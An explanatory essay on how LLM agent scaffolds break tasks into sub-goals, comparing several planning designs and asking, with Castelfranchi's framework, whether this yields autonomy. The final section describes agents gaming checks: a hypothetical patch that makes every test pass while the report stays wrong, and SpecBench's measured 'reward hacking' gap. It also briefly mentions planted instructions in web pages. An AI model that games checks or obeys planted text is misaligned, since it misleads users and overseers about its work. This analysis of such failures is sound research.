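# Sub-goal decomposition in LLM agents: how planning scaffolds work, what they optimise and whether they create autonomy

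## Agent loops, scaffolds, sub-goals and two senses of autonomy

Sub-goal decomposition means breaking a task into intermediate results and working on them one at a time. Computer programs have done this since the 1950s. In an LLM agent, a large language model (LLM) breaks down the task. An LLM is a neural network trained first to continue text, then to follow instructions and request actions such as running a program or searching the web. On its own it only produces text. It becomes an agent when ordinary software calls it repeatedly, carries out the actions it requests and returns the results.

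People disagree about what an LLM agent is working towards and whether picking its own sub-goals makes it autonomous. Both disputes depend on details of the agent's design, which is simpler than the word "agent" suggests.

### From one model call to an agent loop

In a single call, software converts a text prompt into tokens, which are integers standing for entries in the model's vocabulary, and passes them to the model. The model generates further tokens one at a time, the software converts them back into text, and the call ends. The model stores nothing from the call, so if the next call is to build on it, the software has to include the earlier text in the new prompt.

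*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) explains how OpenAI builds Codex CLI, a coding agent that runs on the user's machine, from such calls. Each reply from the model either contains a final message to the user or requests a tool, which is a function the software can run, such as a command on the computer. When the reply requests a tool, the software runs it, appends the output to the prompt and calls the model again. This cycle, called the agent loop, repeats until a reply contains no tool request. One user request can lead to hundreds of tool calls.

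Suppose a shop owner tells an agent that the October sales report is wrong and asks it to find out why and fix it. The figures here are invented, but the sequence of steps is ordinary. On the first call, the model requests the report file, and the software returns it, showing total sales of $48,200. On the second call, the prompt contains the owner's message, the first request and the file. The model requests October's total from the till database, which returns $51,700. Next, the model requests the script that builds the report and finds a line that subtracts refunds from a figure that already excludes them. October's refunds were $3,500, which accounts for the whole gap. The model makes two more requests, to correct the line and rerun the script. It then writes the owner a message without requesting a tool, so the loop stops.

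Nothing in that stopping rule guarantees that the report is now right. The loop ends because the model has stopped asking for things.

The prompt grows with every step because each new prompt contains the whole of the old one. Every model has a context window, which limits the total number of input and output tokens in one call. Bolin describes how the Codex software replaces a conversation that passes a set threshold with a shorter list of items. In early versions, this was a summary written by the model. Such shortening affects goals as well as cost. The owner's request persists through the run only because the software includes it in each prompt, and if a summary omits her remark that refunds looked odd, later calls go ahead without it.

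The scaffold is the software and fixed text that surround the model and run this loop. Many builders, including Bolin, call it a harness. It includes the system prompt, the standing instructions that a designer or operator places before the user's request. Codex divides these instructions among several messages and gives each message a role. System messages carry the most weight, followed by developer messages and then user messages. A Codex prompt would place the shop owner's sentence last, after general instructions written for the particular model, definitions of the available tools, rules about which folders the agent may change and when it must ask permission, and a note of the folder it is working in.

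### Sub-goals and who handles them

So far the shop agent has had no plan. The model picked one action at a time, which was enough to handle a doubled refund. A sub-goal is an intermediate result that an agent pursues because reaching it should serve the assigned goal. Some scaffolds let the model choose whether to write sub-goals down. Codex, for example, gives its model a tool for updating a task plan. Other scaffolds require the model to write them by making separate calls for planning and for acting, though they arrange these calls in quite different ways.

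Where a scaffold does separate them, the planner is the call that writes the list of sub-goals and the executor is the call, or series of calls, that carries them out. Often both are the same model with different instructions. For the shop, the planner might write:

1. Find the days on which the report and the tills disagree.
2. Re-import the missing sales.
3. Rerun the report.
4. Compare the new total with the tills.

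The second item is based on a guess. When the executor finds that no sales are missing and that the script counts refunds twice, the planner replaces the item with "correct the refund line". Rewriting the remaining sub-goals after seeing results is called replanning.

The first item involves thirty-one days of till logs, which could fill the context window with thousands of lines that nobody needs afterwards. A scaffold can give that sub-goal to a subagent, a separate agent loop with its own context window, which works through the logs and reports only the days with discrepancies. The main loop never receives the rest, which saves space but means it has to rely on the subagent's report.

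The last component is the checker, a test, rule or model call that determines whether a sub-goal or the whole task counts as done. In the shop example, it could be a three-line script that compares the report's total with the till total. This script would catch the original error, but it would also pass a report in which the agent had typed $51,700 without fixing the faulty line, and November's report would then be wrong too.

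### From the General Problem Solver to AutoGPT

Programs that generate sub-goals are much older than language models. Allen Newell, J. C. Shaw and Herbert Simon created the General Problem Solver in 1957. *The General Problem Solver*, a Middlesex University teaching page, says the idea was to set up goals and ways of producing and resolving sub-goals, then give the program a problem and let it run. Its method, means-ends analysis, compares the present state with the desired one and sets a sub-goal of reducing the difference. *General Problem Solver (A. Newell & H. Simon)*, an instructional-design reference page, includes a trace of the program rewriting one logical formula into another. The program drops goal 9 as "no easier than Goal 6", tries other rules, and stops at goal 16, when its formula is identical to the target. In 1971 Richard Fikes and Nils Nilsson built STRIPS, a planner that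 worked from a list of actions, each with the conditions it needs and the conditions it brings about. Later, hierarchical task network planners split compound tasks into simpler ones until only directly executable actions remained. People had to describe the problem in a formal language before any of these programs could work on it. An LLM planner can start from a plain sentence such as "the October report is off", but no written definition guarantees that its steps lead to the goal.

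AutoGPT made LLM sub-goals famous. Toran Bruce Richards released it on 30 March 2023 as a program built around GPT-4, which OpenAI had released only weeks earlier. The user gave the agent a name, a role and an objective, with up to five sub-goals, and the program split the work into further sub-tasks and attempted them in turn. The project's front page, *Auto-GPT*, advertised that the program "chains together LLM 'thoughts', to autonomously achieve whatever goal you set". Windows Central's *AutoGPT is the first ChatGPT-based AI tool* similarly described the AI as "doing almost all of the work on its own". In another version of the project's description, quoted in the forum post *Auto GPT open sourced disaster*, however, running without the user's authorisation was an optional mode that the developers did not recommend. AutoGPT often got stuck in loops, made up facts and ran up large bills.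 It has since been superseded by far stronger agents, which often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. But the advertisement's reasoning, that the program is autonomous because it breaks up the goal by itself, is still common.

### Autonomous from whom, and about what

The cognitive scientist Cristiano Castelfranchi, in *Guarantees for Autonomy in Cognitive Agent Architecture* (1995), treated autonomy as a relation. An agent is autonomous from someone or something, so a claim that it is autonomous is incomplete unless it names that other party. In his lecture slides *Goals Ontology & Dynamics in Mind & Society* (2011), Castelfranchi added that the relation holds in a given context and for a given goal. In *Founding Autonomy* (2004), Castelfranchi and Falcone extended the account to resources, so that an agent lacking something it needs for a goal depends on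 the environment or on other agents for that goal.

The shop agent shows why the extra terms are useful. It is autonomous from the owner in finding the cause of the error, since she neither knows the cause nor directs the search. It depends on her for access to the till database, because she holds the password, and it depends on the company that runs the model for every step.

Castelfranchi also distinguishes executive autonomy, the freedom to choose the means to a goal that someone else has set, from motivational autonomy, which is having and forming goals of one's own. In the 2011 slides, Castelfranchi treats motivational autonomy as the "complete/deep/true" form.

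Of executive autonomy the shop agent has plenty. Rino Falcone and Castelfranchi, in *Levels of Delegation and Levels of Help for Agents with Adjustable Autonomy* (1999), call the owner's kind of request open delegation: she asks the agent to bring something about and leaves the plan to it. Telling it to delete a particular line of the script would be closed delegation. They argue that clients often delegate openly because they have to, since part of the plan depends on local, up-to-date knowledge that they lack. That is exactly the owner's position. In their model the agent's autonomy grows as the client specifies less, leaves more decisions to the agent and gives up more of the checking. The owner could compare the totals herself, ask her bookkeeper to do it, leave it to the agent or let nobody do it, and the agent's autonomy differs accordingly even if its plan is the same each time. (In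 the 1999 paper "executive autonomy" covers only the carrying out of a fully specified plan, and choosing the plan is "planning autonomy". The two men later used the term for any freedom over means, which is the more useful sense for LLM agents.)

Falcone and Castelfranchi warn that under open delegation, the better an agent is at solving problems and making plans, the more likely it is to deliver something the client did not expect. The shop agent might conclude that the whole report is badly designed and rebuild it. The owner could fairly complain that the agent has a mind of its own, but in Falcone and Castelfranchi's scheme it is still helping, because it is trying to serve her goal better than she asked. They deliberately leave the agent's own goals out of the model. Surprising behaviour is weak evidence of motivational autonomy, because executive autonomy also produces surprises.

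According to Castelfranchi, an agent's goals can be built in by evolution or design, written in from outside, learned, adopted from another agent, or discovered by reasoning. Planning belongs in the last category. It produces instrumental goals, whose value derives from the ends they serve. If the owner writes back that October was fine after all, there is no longer any reason to "find the days that disagree". On this view, a planner could generate any number of sub-goals without adding motivational autonomy.

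That does not settle the matter, for two reasons. First, Castelfranchi's list also includes learning processes that turn a means into an end, so an instrumental goal could in principle outlive its purpose. Whether this happens in LLM agents needs to be tested. Second, it is unclear how the owner's goal gets into the agent. In Castelfranchi's sense, an agent adopts a goal only if it could have declined and has some motive for going along. A goal that someone writes in from outside involves no such choice. An instruction in a prompt looks more like writing in, because engineers have trained the model to follow instructions, but models do refuse some requests, so it does not clearly fit either category.

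Omicini (2013), in *On Autonomy*, a set of lecture slides, draws from the 1995 paper a demanding set of conditions for an agent to be fully autonomous from other agents. Its own goals do not derive from anyone else's will, it adopts other agents' goals only when it thinks doing so will help achieve some of its own, and nobody can alter its goals except by changing its beliefs. The shop agent seems to fail at least the last condition, since whoever edits the system prompt can redirect it without persuading it of anything. It would still count as "fully autonomous" on a US military scale that Omicini also quotes, which only requires a system to take goals from humans and turn them into tasks without further human interaction.

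### Two questions and the evidence for them

The first question is what an agent of this kind optimises, meaning which result its behaviour pushes towards. In the shop, that could be the result specified by the owner's sentence, the operator's system prompt or the checker's test, or the one favoured by whatever tendencies training left in the model. When all goes well, these favour the same result, but in the case of the typed-in $51,700 they favour different ones. The second question is whether the system is autonomous. Following Castelfranchi, we have to specify from whom, about which goal, and whether in its means or its ends.

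Different kinds of evidence help answer different parts of these questions. Code and prompts show what text reaches the model and what stops the loop, but not what the model does with the text. Mathematical arguments can establish when splitting a task should help, if their assumptions hold for real models. In controlled experiments, researchers can remove the planner or plant a competing goal while keeping everything else the same. Measurements of everyday use record how long people let agents run and how often they step in. This helps us assess executive autonomy, but much less so motivational autonomy. Builders' case reports include details that experiments lack, but usually have no comparison. Philosophical arguments are needed because no measurement can determine which sense of autonomy should count.

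## What the code and prompts show about breaking a task into sub-goals

Many builders publish the code of their scaffolds and the exact text they send to the model. Any text in a prompt comes from one of four sources: a designer who wrote it in advance, the user, a tool's output, or the model's output from an earlier call. Reading the code makes it fairly easy to find out which source each sub-goal came from and which sources can replace it later.

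The designs below differ mainly in when the model writes its sub-goals down and what leads to a revision.

### Acting without a written plan

The shop agent's loop descends from *ReAct* (2022). An agent normally has a set *A* of possible actions, such as running a search or opening a file. ReAct enlarges this set to *A* ∪ *L*, where *L* is the space of language, so the model can also produce a "thought". The software does nothing with a thought except add it to the text for the next call:

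```
text = worked examples + task
repeat until the model gives a final answer or the step limit is reached:
    output = model(text)
    text = text + output
    if output is an action:
        text = text + result of the action
```

A thought can contain a sub-goal, such as "first I need the till total". But the software keeps no list of sub-goals, so it can't mark one as done or detect that the model has abandoned it. If the model changes its plan, the next thought simply differs from the last.

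ReAct's designers influence the model's thoughts through worked examples. People solved sample tasks and wrote their own thoughts next to the actions they took. During a run, the model generates its own thoughts in the same style.

### Plan, execute, replan

The next design stores the sub-goals separately. LangChain, a company that makes software for building agents, traces it to a paper on "plan-and-solve" prompting and to BabyAGI, a task-list program from around the same time as AutoGPT. Part of the design's appeal was its lower cost. LangChain's *Plan-and-Execute Agents* (2024) recommended using a large model for the plan and smaller, cheaper ones for the steps.

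In outline:

```
plan = planner(task)
done = []
repeat until the step limit is reached:
    result = executor(first step of plan)
    add the step and its result to done
    reply = planner(task, plan, done)
    if reply contains a final answer: return it
    plan = steps in reply
```

OpenSearch's *Plan-execute-reflect agents*, a documentation page for an open-source search engine, contains the full default prompts for these agents. The planner's prompt contains, in a fixed order, descriptions of the tools, the designers' request for a plan made of simple steps, the user's text after the word "Objective", and a reminder about the reply format. A longer system prompt sets out rules for planning. The model must reply with two fields, one for the remaining steps and one for the final result. It leaves the result empty while work remains and the steps empty when it has finished.

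Here is how the shop owner's request would go through those templates, assuming the operator has added tools to read the tills and to edit and run the report script. The templates are real, but the model's replies are invented and shortened.

| Call | Text that enters, and who wrote it | Text that leaves (all by the model) | What the software does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Planner | Designer: planning rules, tool descriptions, reply format. User: "The October sales report is wrong. Find out why and fix it." | Steps: find the days on which the report and the tills disagree; re-import the missing sales; rerun the report; compare the new total with the tills. Result: empty. | Stores the list and passes on the first step |
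| 2. Executor | Designer: execution rules. Model: the first step. | "Nine days differ. No sales are missing. Each gap equals that day's refunds, $3,500 in all. The script subtracts refunds from a figure that already excludes them." | Stores the step with its result |
| 3. Planner | Designer: the same rules, plus a request to update the plan. User: the same sentence. Model: the old plan and the completed step with its result. | Steps: correct the refund line in the script; rerun the report; compare the new total with the tills. Result: empty. | Replaces the list and passes on the new first step |
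| 4. Executor | Designer: execution rules. Model: "Correct the refund line in the script." | "Line corrected." | Stores the step with its result |
| 5–8. Planner and executor in turn | As in calls 3 and 4 | Two shrinking plans, then two results: the report now shows $51,700, and so do the tills. | Stores each result and replaces the plan each time |
| 9. Planner | As in call 3, with four completed steps | Steps: empty. Result: an explanation for the owner. | Sends the result and stops |

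Each executor row is a whole agent loop with several model calls and tool requests of its own.

The guess about missing sales disappeared at call 3. In a sense the agent noticed its mistake, but it did so in a call that the designers had built in. OpenSearch's software calls the planner again after every step, whether the step went well or badly. If the executor had found missing sales, the software would have made the same call, and the plan would have lost only its first item.

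The owner's sentence goes into every planner call, but it may not go into the executor calls. OpenSearch's executor instructions have no slot for the objective and tell the model to carry out whatever the planner has provided. The executor therefore takes instructions from the planner as the whole agent takes them from the owner. The only task given to the call that edits the shop's script is "Correct the refund line in the script". If the owner had added "but don't touch the script before asking me", her condition would affect that call only if the planner had copied it into the step.

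*Plan-Execute Agent*, from CloudWeGo, an open-source project for building server software, describes a slightly different implementation. Its executor receives the current plan and the completed steps as well as the step to work on. Its replanner has exactly two tools, one for submitting a new plan and one for responding to the user. A reply that uses neither causes an error, so the model must either continue or finish at this point.

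Both versions also have limits that apply whether or not the goal has been met. OpenSearch stops after twenty steps by default. CloudWeGo's executor gets twenty rounds per step by default, and the outer loop has its own cap. An agent can therefore stop because it has finished, because the model wrongly reports that it has finished, or because it has reached a limit.

An agent can do work that doesn't appear in its plan. In a log from a real run in CloudWeGo's *Build Your First AI Agent with Eino ADK*, a user asks for the first column of a spreadsheet to be saved in a new file. The planner writes three steps: load the file, extract the column and save it. The executor passes the work to a coding agent, whose first attempt at the extraction fails because that piece of code doesn't load the data. The model reads the error message, adds a line that loads the file and runs the code again. This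 repair happens within a step, and neither the planner nor the user asked for it.

By the end, the saved plan has two items, both ticked, and the working folder contains two new files with similar names. The replanner's output gives one file as the result and the final report gives the other. Each has a field marked "success", which the model filled in. This is harmless here, but a tick in a plan is just more model output unless another component has checked it.

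### Splitting a sub-goal only after a failure

Planning everything first has an obvious cost: some tasks don't need it. Prasad, Koller and colleagues (2023), in *ADaPT*, reversed the order. Their software first gives the whole task to the executor, and calls the planner only if the executor fails:

```
solve(task, depth):
    if depth exceeds the maximum: return failure
    if executor(task) reports "task completed": return success
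    steps, operator = planner(task)
    outcomes = solve(each step, depth + 1)
    return outcomes combined by operator
```

The planner joins the parts of a split task with AND or OR. With AND, every part has to succeed. In one example, a simulated household robot has to put a clean mug on a desk. The executor fails, so the planner splits the task, and one of the parts is to find a mug. If the executor fails at that too, the planner splits it into looking on the countertop OR looking in the cabinet. The software tries the cabinet only if the executor doesn't find a mug on the countertop.

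Plans are short, typically three to five steps. Prasad and colleagues argue that a ten-step plan written before the mug's location is known would base later steps on early guesses. The maximum depth of decomposition was three in two of their three test environments and four in the third.

The designers chose to split tasks on failure and set how deep the splitting can go, but the model determines the parts. The model also determines whether a task has failed, because splitting depends on whether the executor itself reports "task completed" or "task failed". Prasad and colleagues compared these reports with the true outcomes in their test environments and found a close match. The design depends on that match, because a task wrongly reported as completed is never split.

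The last line of the pseudocode combines the reports on the parts of a split task, but the software never checks whether the original task is done. If the planner splits the owner's request into "find the error" AND "correct the script", the software counts the request as done when both parts succeed, even if nobody has rerun the report.

### A graph of sub-goals, each with its own context

A list puts sub-goals in order even though they may not need one. In Task-Decoupled Planning, the design Li, Xu and colleagues (2026) present in *Beyond Entangled Planning*, the model writes a graph instead. Each sub-goal has an identifier, a description and a list of the sub-goals it depends on. The idea also appears in ordinary software. In one of CloudWeGo's modules, each task record has fields for the tasks it blocks and the tasks that block it.

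Li and colleagues divide the work among a supervisor, a planner and an executor, all of them model calls:

```
graph = supervisor(task)
repeat until the task is done or the step limit is reached:
    for each sub-goal whose dependencies are complete:
        plan = planner(sub-goal)
        repeat until the sub-goal is done:
            carry out executor(plan)
            status = supervisor(sub-goal, latest result)
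            if status calls for it: plan = planner(sub-goal, result)
    graph = supervisor(graph, results)
```

One example is a five-day trip from Colorado Springs to two cities in Illinois on a budget of $1,900. The user hasn't named the cities, so the supervisor makes choosing them the first sub-goal. Finding flights and finding accommodation both depend on that choice but not on each other. While working on flights, the agent finds no return flight from Peoria on the planned date and rewrites the plan for that sub-goal to consider other transport. The accommodation search continues without the flight records in its prompt.

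The system replans in two ways. After every action, a supervisor call labels the sub-goal completed, failed or in need of more steps, and indicates whether the plan for it needs replacing. Li and colleagues instruct the model to replace plans as little as possible, and list the grounds for doing so: repeated failures, an obstacle the plan can't handle, or a missing essential step. After each batch of sub-goals, another supervisor call can revise the graph by rewording unfinished sub-goals, adding new ones or removing ones that seem unnecessary or impossible.

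The agent has quite a lot of freedom to change its sub-goals, but some of its behaviour comes from the prompts. If no sub-goal is ready to run and the task is incomplete, Li and colleagues instruct the model to add new ones. They don't give it the option of giving up at that point, and only the step limit (30, 50 or 60 actions, depending on the test) ends the attempt. An observer who saw the agent drop one sub-goal and add two others might well think it was setting its own agenda, but the persistence that appears in the log is at least partly a result of that instruction.

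All six of the paper's published prompts, including the planner's and the executor's, have a slot for the overall task. This contradicts the paper's text, according to which the planner and executor receive only the current sub-goal, the results it depends on and the record of work on it so far. The call that looks for flights therefore receives the traveller's full request, whereas the OpenSearch executor receives only the step it has to carry out. This is a substantial difference for anyone asking what an agent is working towards, and the architecture diagram doesn't show it.

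### A plan with exactly four slots

In the designs discussed so far, the model chooses how many sub-goals to write, within loose guidance. Jung and Jung (2026) instead fixed the number at four in *SGG-ReflAct*. They chose four because it was the median length of a sub-goal sequence in ScienceWorld, a text simulation of science experiments. They also used it for a household simulation and a set of text adventure games, to avoid tuning the number for each.

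A single planning call before the first action fills the four slots. The plan then appears near the front of every prompt and never changes. At each turn the model names the sub-goal it is working on, writes a sentence about its progress, and chooses an action. The user's end-goal stays in the system prompt throughout.

The software reads only the action from the model's reply. It does not extract the name of the current sub-goal or check whether the model has finished the previous one. The model could move from the first sub-goal to the fourth and back, and the code would treat it no differently. The plan is rigid, but the software doesn't enforce it, so the sub-goals affect the model only as text that it reads. If the planning call leaves out a requirement, there is no mechanism for adding it later, as Jung and Jung acknowledge.

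They also built a version that searches for a better plan. The model proposes several possible sub-goals for each slot, rates every partial plan from 0 to 1, and the software keeps the two best. The score of a partial plan with *d* sub-goals is the product of the ratings of all its beginnings:

score(*g*₁, …, *g*<sub>*d*</sub>) = *r*(*g*₁) × *r*(*g*₁, *g*₂) × … × *r*(*g*₁, …, *g*<sub>*d*</sub>)

where *r* is the model's rating. The first sub-goal features in every factor, so a poor start counts against a plan all the way through. The search takes up to 42 calls where the simple version takes one. Here the model writes the candidate sub-goals and grades them too, but it grades them against a rubric that Jung and Jung wrote, for a goal that came with the task.

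The agent in this system chose its own sub-goals, but two researchers had decided there would be four of them before it saw a task.

### A lead agent, subagents and a to-do list

Deep Agents, LangChain's library for longer tasks, by contrast leaves most of the structure to the model. *Deep Agents from zero* (Baeke, 2026) lists what a new agent gets without configuration: tools for reading and writing files, a tool called `task` for starting subagents, and automatic shortening of long conversations. By default, the files exist only in the agent's stored state, so a report the agent writes is not saved to the user's disk.

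Older guides also describe a built-in to-do list, but that changed in July 2026. Runkle (2026), in *Deep Agents v0.7*, announced that LangChain had removed the library's general system prompt and made the list optional, since its own tests showed no significant benefit from it. According to LangChain's *Changelog*, the fixed text at the start of a typical call fell from 5,395 tokens to 1,895. The settings for OpenAI's Codex models still turn the list on, and Runkle still recommends it for long tasks, for weaker models and for products where the user wants to watch the plan.

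Each item on LangChain's to-do list has a description and a status of pending, in progress or completed. The instructions for using the list, in LangChain's *WRITE_TODOS_TOOL_DESCRIPTION*, are much longer than the code for an item. LangChain asks the model to skip the list for jobs of fewer than three steps, add follow-up tasks as it discovers them, delete tasks that no longer matter, and mark a task completed only when it has fully accomplished it. Google's coding agent, Gemini CLI, has a tool with the same name and nearly the same form. Gemini CLI's *Todo tool (write_todos)* describes it as a way to show users the plan and keep the agent from losing track of its goal.

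LangChain's *Subagents* describes how a lead agent delegates work. The designer gives each kind of subagent a name, a description, a system prompt and, if needed, its own tools and model. The lead agent uses the descriptions to decide when to delegate. An ordinary subagent starts with only its system prompt and the lead agent's description of the job, and returns only its final result. Anthropic describes the same arrangement for its coding agent, Claude Code. A newer "fork" mode in Deep Agents, still in beta, also gives the subagent the lead agent's conversation, for jobs that continue work already under way.

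For the shop, the operator has to switch on the list, define a subagent for reading till logs, and connect the agent's tools to the real script and tills. The run might then go as follows, again with invented model replies.

| Call | Text that enters, and who wrote it | Text that leaves (all by the model) | What the software does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Lead agent | Designer: the shop's system prompt, tool descriptions, rules for the list. User: the owner's sentence. | A to-do list with the same four items as before, the first in progress | Stores the list |
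| 2. Lead agent | Everything from call 1, plus the model's list | A job for a subagent: "Compare October's daily totals in the report with the tills. Return the days that differ, both totals and the day's refunds." | Starts a separate loop |
| 3. Subagent (many calls) | Designer: the subagent's system prompt. Model: the lead agent's description of the job. | "Nine days differ. Each gap equals that day's refunds, $3,500 in all. No sales are missing." | Returns this text and leaves the logs behind |
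| 4. Lead agent | Everything so far except the subagent's working | Requests to save the nine days in a notes file and open the report script | Saves the file and returns the script |
| 5. Lead agent | The same, plus the script | A new list: first item completed, second item now "correct the refund line" | Replaces the old list |
| 6–8. Lead agent | The growing conversation | Requests to change the line, rerun the report and read the till total | Carries out each request; both totals are $51,700 |
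| 9. Lead agent | The same, plus both totals | A new list with every item completed | Replaces the old list |
| 10. Lead agent | The same, plus the final list | A message to the owner, with no tool request | Stops |

The fix is the same, but here the revision at call 5 came from the model, as a request to replace the list. The software did not require a new plan, so the model could equally have corrected the script and left "re-import the missing sales" on the list for good. The loop ends when a reply contains no tool request, as in Codex's plain loop, not when every item is ticked. LangChain's instructions include a warning to the model that ticking the last item does not count as answering the user.

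This time, the call that edits the script includes the owner's sentence, so it would also include her condition about asking first. The subagent doesn't receive that sentence. If she had mentioned that the tills were down on 14 October, the subagent would have that information only if the lead agent passed it on.

### Who may change what

In every one of these designs, the goal comes from outside and the model writes the sub-goals. They differ in how sub-goals change and how a run ends:

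| Design | Who writes the sub-goals | What leads to a revision | What ends the run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step-by-step acting | The model, in passing | Nothing specific; any new thought can differ | A final answer or the step limit |
| Plan, execute, replan | The planner | A scheduled call after every step | A final result or the step limit |
| Splitting on failure | The planner, a few at a time | The executor's report of failure | The combined reports or the depth limit |
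| Graph of sub-goals | The supervisor, with a planner for each one | The supervisor's verdict after each action and each batch | A completed task or the step limit |
| Four fixed slots | One planning call | Nothing; the plan stays as it is | The end of the task or the step limit |
| Lead agent and subagents | The lead agent | The model's own request | A reply with no tool request |

Limits that the code enforces on the model are much firmer than those stated only in a prompt. In LangChain's *TodoListMiddleware*, each update replaces the entire to-do list, so the code allows only one update per turn. LangChain also tells the model not to change completed tasks, but only in a prompt. Since every update supplies a whole new list, the model could still drop or reword a completed task. Li and colleagues' request to minimise replanning and OpenSearch's rule against inventing tools are also only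 prompt instructions, although a request for a tool that doesn't exist would at least fail. The code is good evidence of the limits it enforces, but a prompt instruction shows only how the designers hoped the model would behave.

The claim that the goal comes from outside is not peculiar to these programs. Qi, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Individual Intelligence*, a survey of LLM agents, define planning as a function

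*u*<sub>*t*:*t*+*k*</sub> = *P*(*g*, *r*<sub>*t*</sub>, *c*<sub>*t*</sub>)

which takes a goal *g*, the model's current reasoning *r* and the relevant context *c*, and returns the next few actions *u*. The reasoning and the context carry a time index *t*, because they change as the agent works. The goal has none. There is an equation for updating the agent's memory and none for updating *g*. Yet in the paragraph that introduces this definition, Qi and colleagues list "formulate goals" among the abilities that turn a model into an agent. If they mean sub-goals, the prose and the mathematics agree. If they mean goals in Castelfranchi's motivational sense, their formal agent doesn't have any means of forming them.

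Real scaffolds don't match the equation exactly. In Deep Agents, the user's request is one message in a conversation, and by default the software starts summarising once the conversation fills 85 per cent of the context window. After that, later calls may get the request only in the model's paraphrase. Baeke also describes an optional memory feature that loads a file into the system prompt at the start of each run and lets the agent edit that file. With permanent storage, text the model writes in one run becomes part of its instructions in later runs. A designer has to switch this feature on, and can require a person to approve each edit. But it could let a model give itself a lasting goal, and it is the only place in these six designs where the usual division of labour breaks down. The code shows that this is possible, but not whether any model has used the feature for more than remembering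 simple preferences, such as a date format.

When a model writes a plan and then succeeds, the code and prompts don't show whether the plan guided it. A thought, a four-slot plan and a ticked to-do item are all text that enters the next call, but their presence doesn't establish that they affected the result. *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) tested the original explanation for ReAct's success, which was that written thoughts, interleaved with actions, helped the model decide what to do. When the researchers varied the prompts, neither the interleaving nor the content of the guidance accounted for the results. Performance depended on how closely the worked examples resembled the task, and changes as small as swapping in synonyms could hurt it. Those were older models, which relied on examples far more than current ones need to, but the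 difficulty of inferring a plan's effect from its presence is not specific to them.

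## Where the objective comes from

Optimising means favouring whatever scores higher on some measure. The code of a plain agent loop contains no such measure. Gui (2026), in *Coding or Cheating?*, writes the loop out in about ten lines, none of which computes a score or compares results. The loop stops at the first reply that requests no tool.

A scaffold that only calls the model in a loop optimises nothing. Some scaffolds optimise a score by producing several candidates and keeping the one that scores highest. Training can also optimise the model itself by adjusting its weights (the numbers that determine its output) until it reaches rewarded results more often. Saying that "the agent optimises its goal" obscures the differences between these arrangements, including the different ways they fail.

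### Four ways in

An LLM agent can get an objective from the user's request, the designer's prompts and limits, the checkers, or the dispositions the model acquired in training.

An agent's objective can come from a request, such as the owner's sentence about the October report. Designers also contribute to it, as with Li and colleagues' instruction to add new sub-goals when none is ready and OpenSearch's limit of twenty steps. A checker contributes by defining what counts as done. Another source is a disposition, a tendency that appears even without an instruction for it in the prompt.

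The model derives sub-goals from its objective, so they are not a separate source of it. Tool output is not a source either, although a web page can contain planted instructions. If the model follows those instructions, it does so because training made it likely to treat such text as a request.

Dispositions are the hardest of the four to observe. Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025) describe a harmless one in *EvilGenie*. Google's Gemini CLI, running Gemini 2.5 Pro, sometimes deleted the test files from its working folder after solving the problem correctly, which gained it nothing. The researchers suspect that Google had trained the model to clean up its own test files. One way to isolate such tendencies is to keep the scaffold fixed and change the model. Gui gave every model the same tools and instructions, so differences in their behaviour had to come from their training.

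### Every check passes and the report is still wrong

A scaffold with checkers typically works like this:

```
repeat until every check passes or the step limit is reached:
    let the model work on the task
```

Two results that both pass are equal here, even if one is far better. Herbert Simon, one of the creators of the General Problem Solver, called this kind of settling for good enough "satisficing". Everything then depends on the conditions. Let *c*₁ to *c*<sub>*n*</sub> be the checks and *G* the user's goal. Anyone who relies on the loop is assuming that

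*c*₁ ∧ *c*₂ ∧ … ∧ *c*<sub>*n*</sub> ⇒ *G*

or in words, that if all the checks pass, the goal is met. The code doesn't establish this, and one situation in which every check passes and *G* is false is enough to refute it.

For the shop, let *G* mean that every figure in the October report agrees with the tills and that the script will go on producing correct figures. Suppose the operator attaches one check to each item of the revised plan:

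| Check | What it tests | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| *c*₁ | The agent has listed the days that disagree | Pass: nine days |
| *c*₂ | The script has changed and runs without an error | Pass |
| *c*₃ | The report is newer than the script | Pass |
| *c*₄ | The report's October total equals the tills' total | Pass: both $51,700 |

Suppose the agent leaves the faulty refund line alone and adds another line that raises the monthly total by $3,500. The script starts from $51,700, subtracts $3,500 in refunds and adds $3,500 back. All four checks pass. But the figures for nine days are still too low, so the daily figures add up to $48,200 while the reported monthly total is $51,700. If November sales are $54,000 after refunds of $2,900, the script will report $54,600, which is $600 too much.

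The checkers are at fault. They test one monthly total, while *G* concerns every figure and how the script calculates it, so they would have passed the same patch from a careless bookkeeper. The model's training may explain why it wrote a patch, and a model with better habits would have corrected the line and made the weak checks harmless. The owner's request is not at fault, because she asked the agent to find out why the report was wrong and fix it, and a constant that hides the gap is not a fix. The designer's prompts are not at fault either, because they only asked for a plan made of simple steps.

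Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026), in *SpecBench*, turned this kind of failure into an experiment. They set coding agents thirty tasks, from a program that reads a common data format to a whole operating-system kernel. Each agent received a written specification and a set of visible tests, which exercised the required features one at a time. Zhao and colleagues kept back a further set of tests that combined the same features and added no new requirements. They then measured the gap:

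gap = share of visible tests passed − share of held-out tests passed

In the database task, the visible tests covered selecting, joining and grouping records separately, and agents often wrote separate code for each operation. One such database passed every visible test but only 35 per cent of the held-out ones, so *G* was false even though each *c* was true. Its grouping code, for example, couldn't find columns that a join had brought in.

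Zhao and colleagues call the gap "reward hacking", the usual term for earning a reward without doing the intended task. The label seems too strong for the database, where the agent had built parts that didn't fit together and, as they accept, wasn't deliberately cheating. Deliberate exploits were rare across the study, and weaker models had larger gaps despite nearly identical visible scores, which suggests lack of skill more than deliberate cheating. The gap is better read as how much passing the tests overstates the result, whatever the cause. The worst gap was 21 percentage points where the reference solution ran to fewer than 10,000 lines of code, and 100 points where it ran to more than 25,000.

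The obvious remedy is to add checks, and Zhao and colleagues tested how the gap changes when agents can also see tests that combine features. For the database, it fell from 35 points to 9. For a C compiler (a program that translates C code into machine instructions), it rose by 25 points, and on several other tasks it barely moved. More checks rule out more wrong results, but they don't help much if the model can't produce the right one.

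### Keeping the candidate with the highest score

Other scaffolds generate several candidates and have a judge, which can be a test suite, a rule or a model call, give each candidate *x* a score *J*(*x*). The scaffold then keeps

*x*\* = the candidate with the highest *J*(*x*)

This expression does not include *V*(*x*), the value of a candidate to the user. The user gets the best candidate only if *J* and *V* agree on which one that is. A judge can rank most candidates sensibly and still put the wrong one first.

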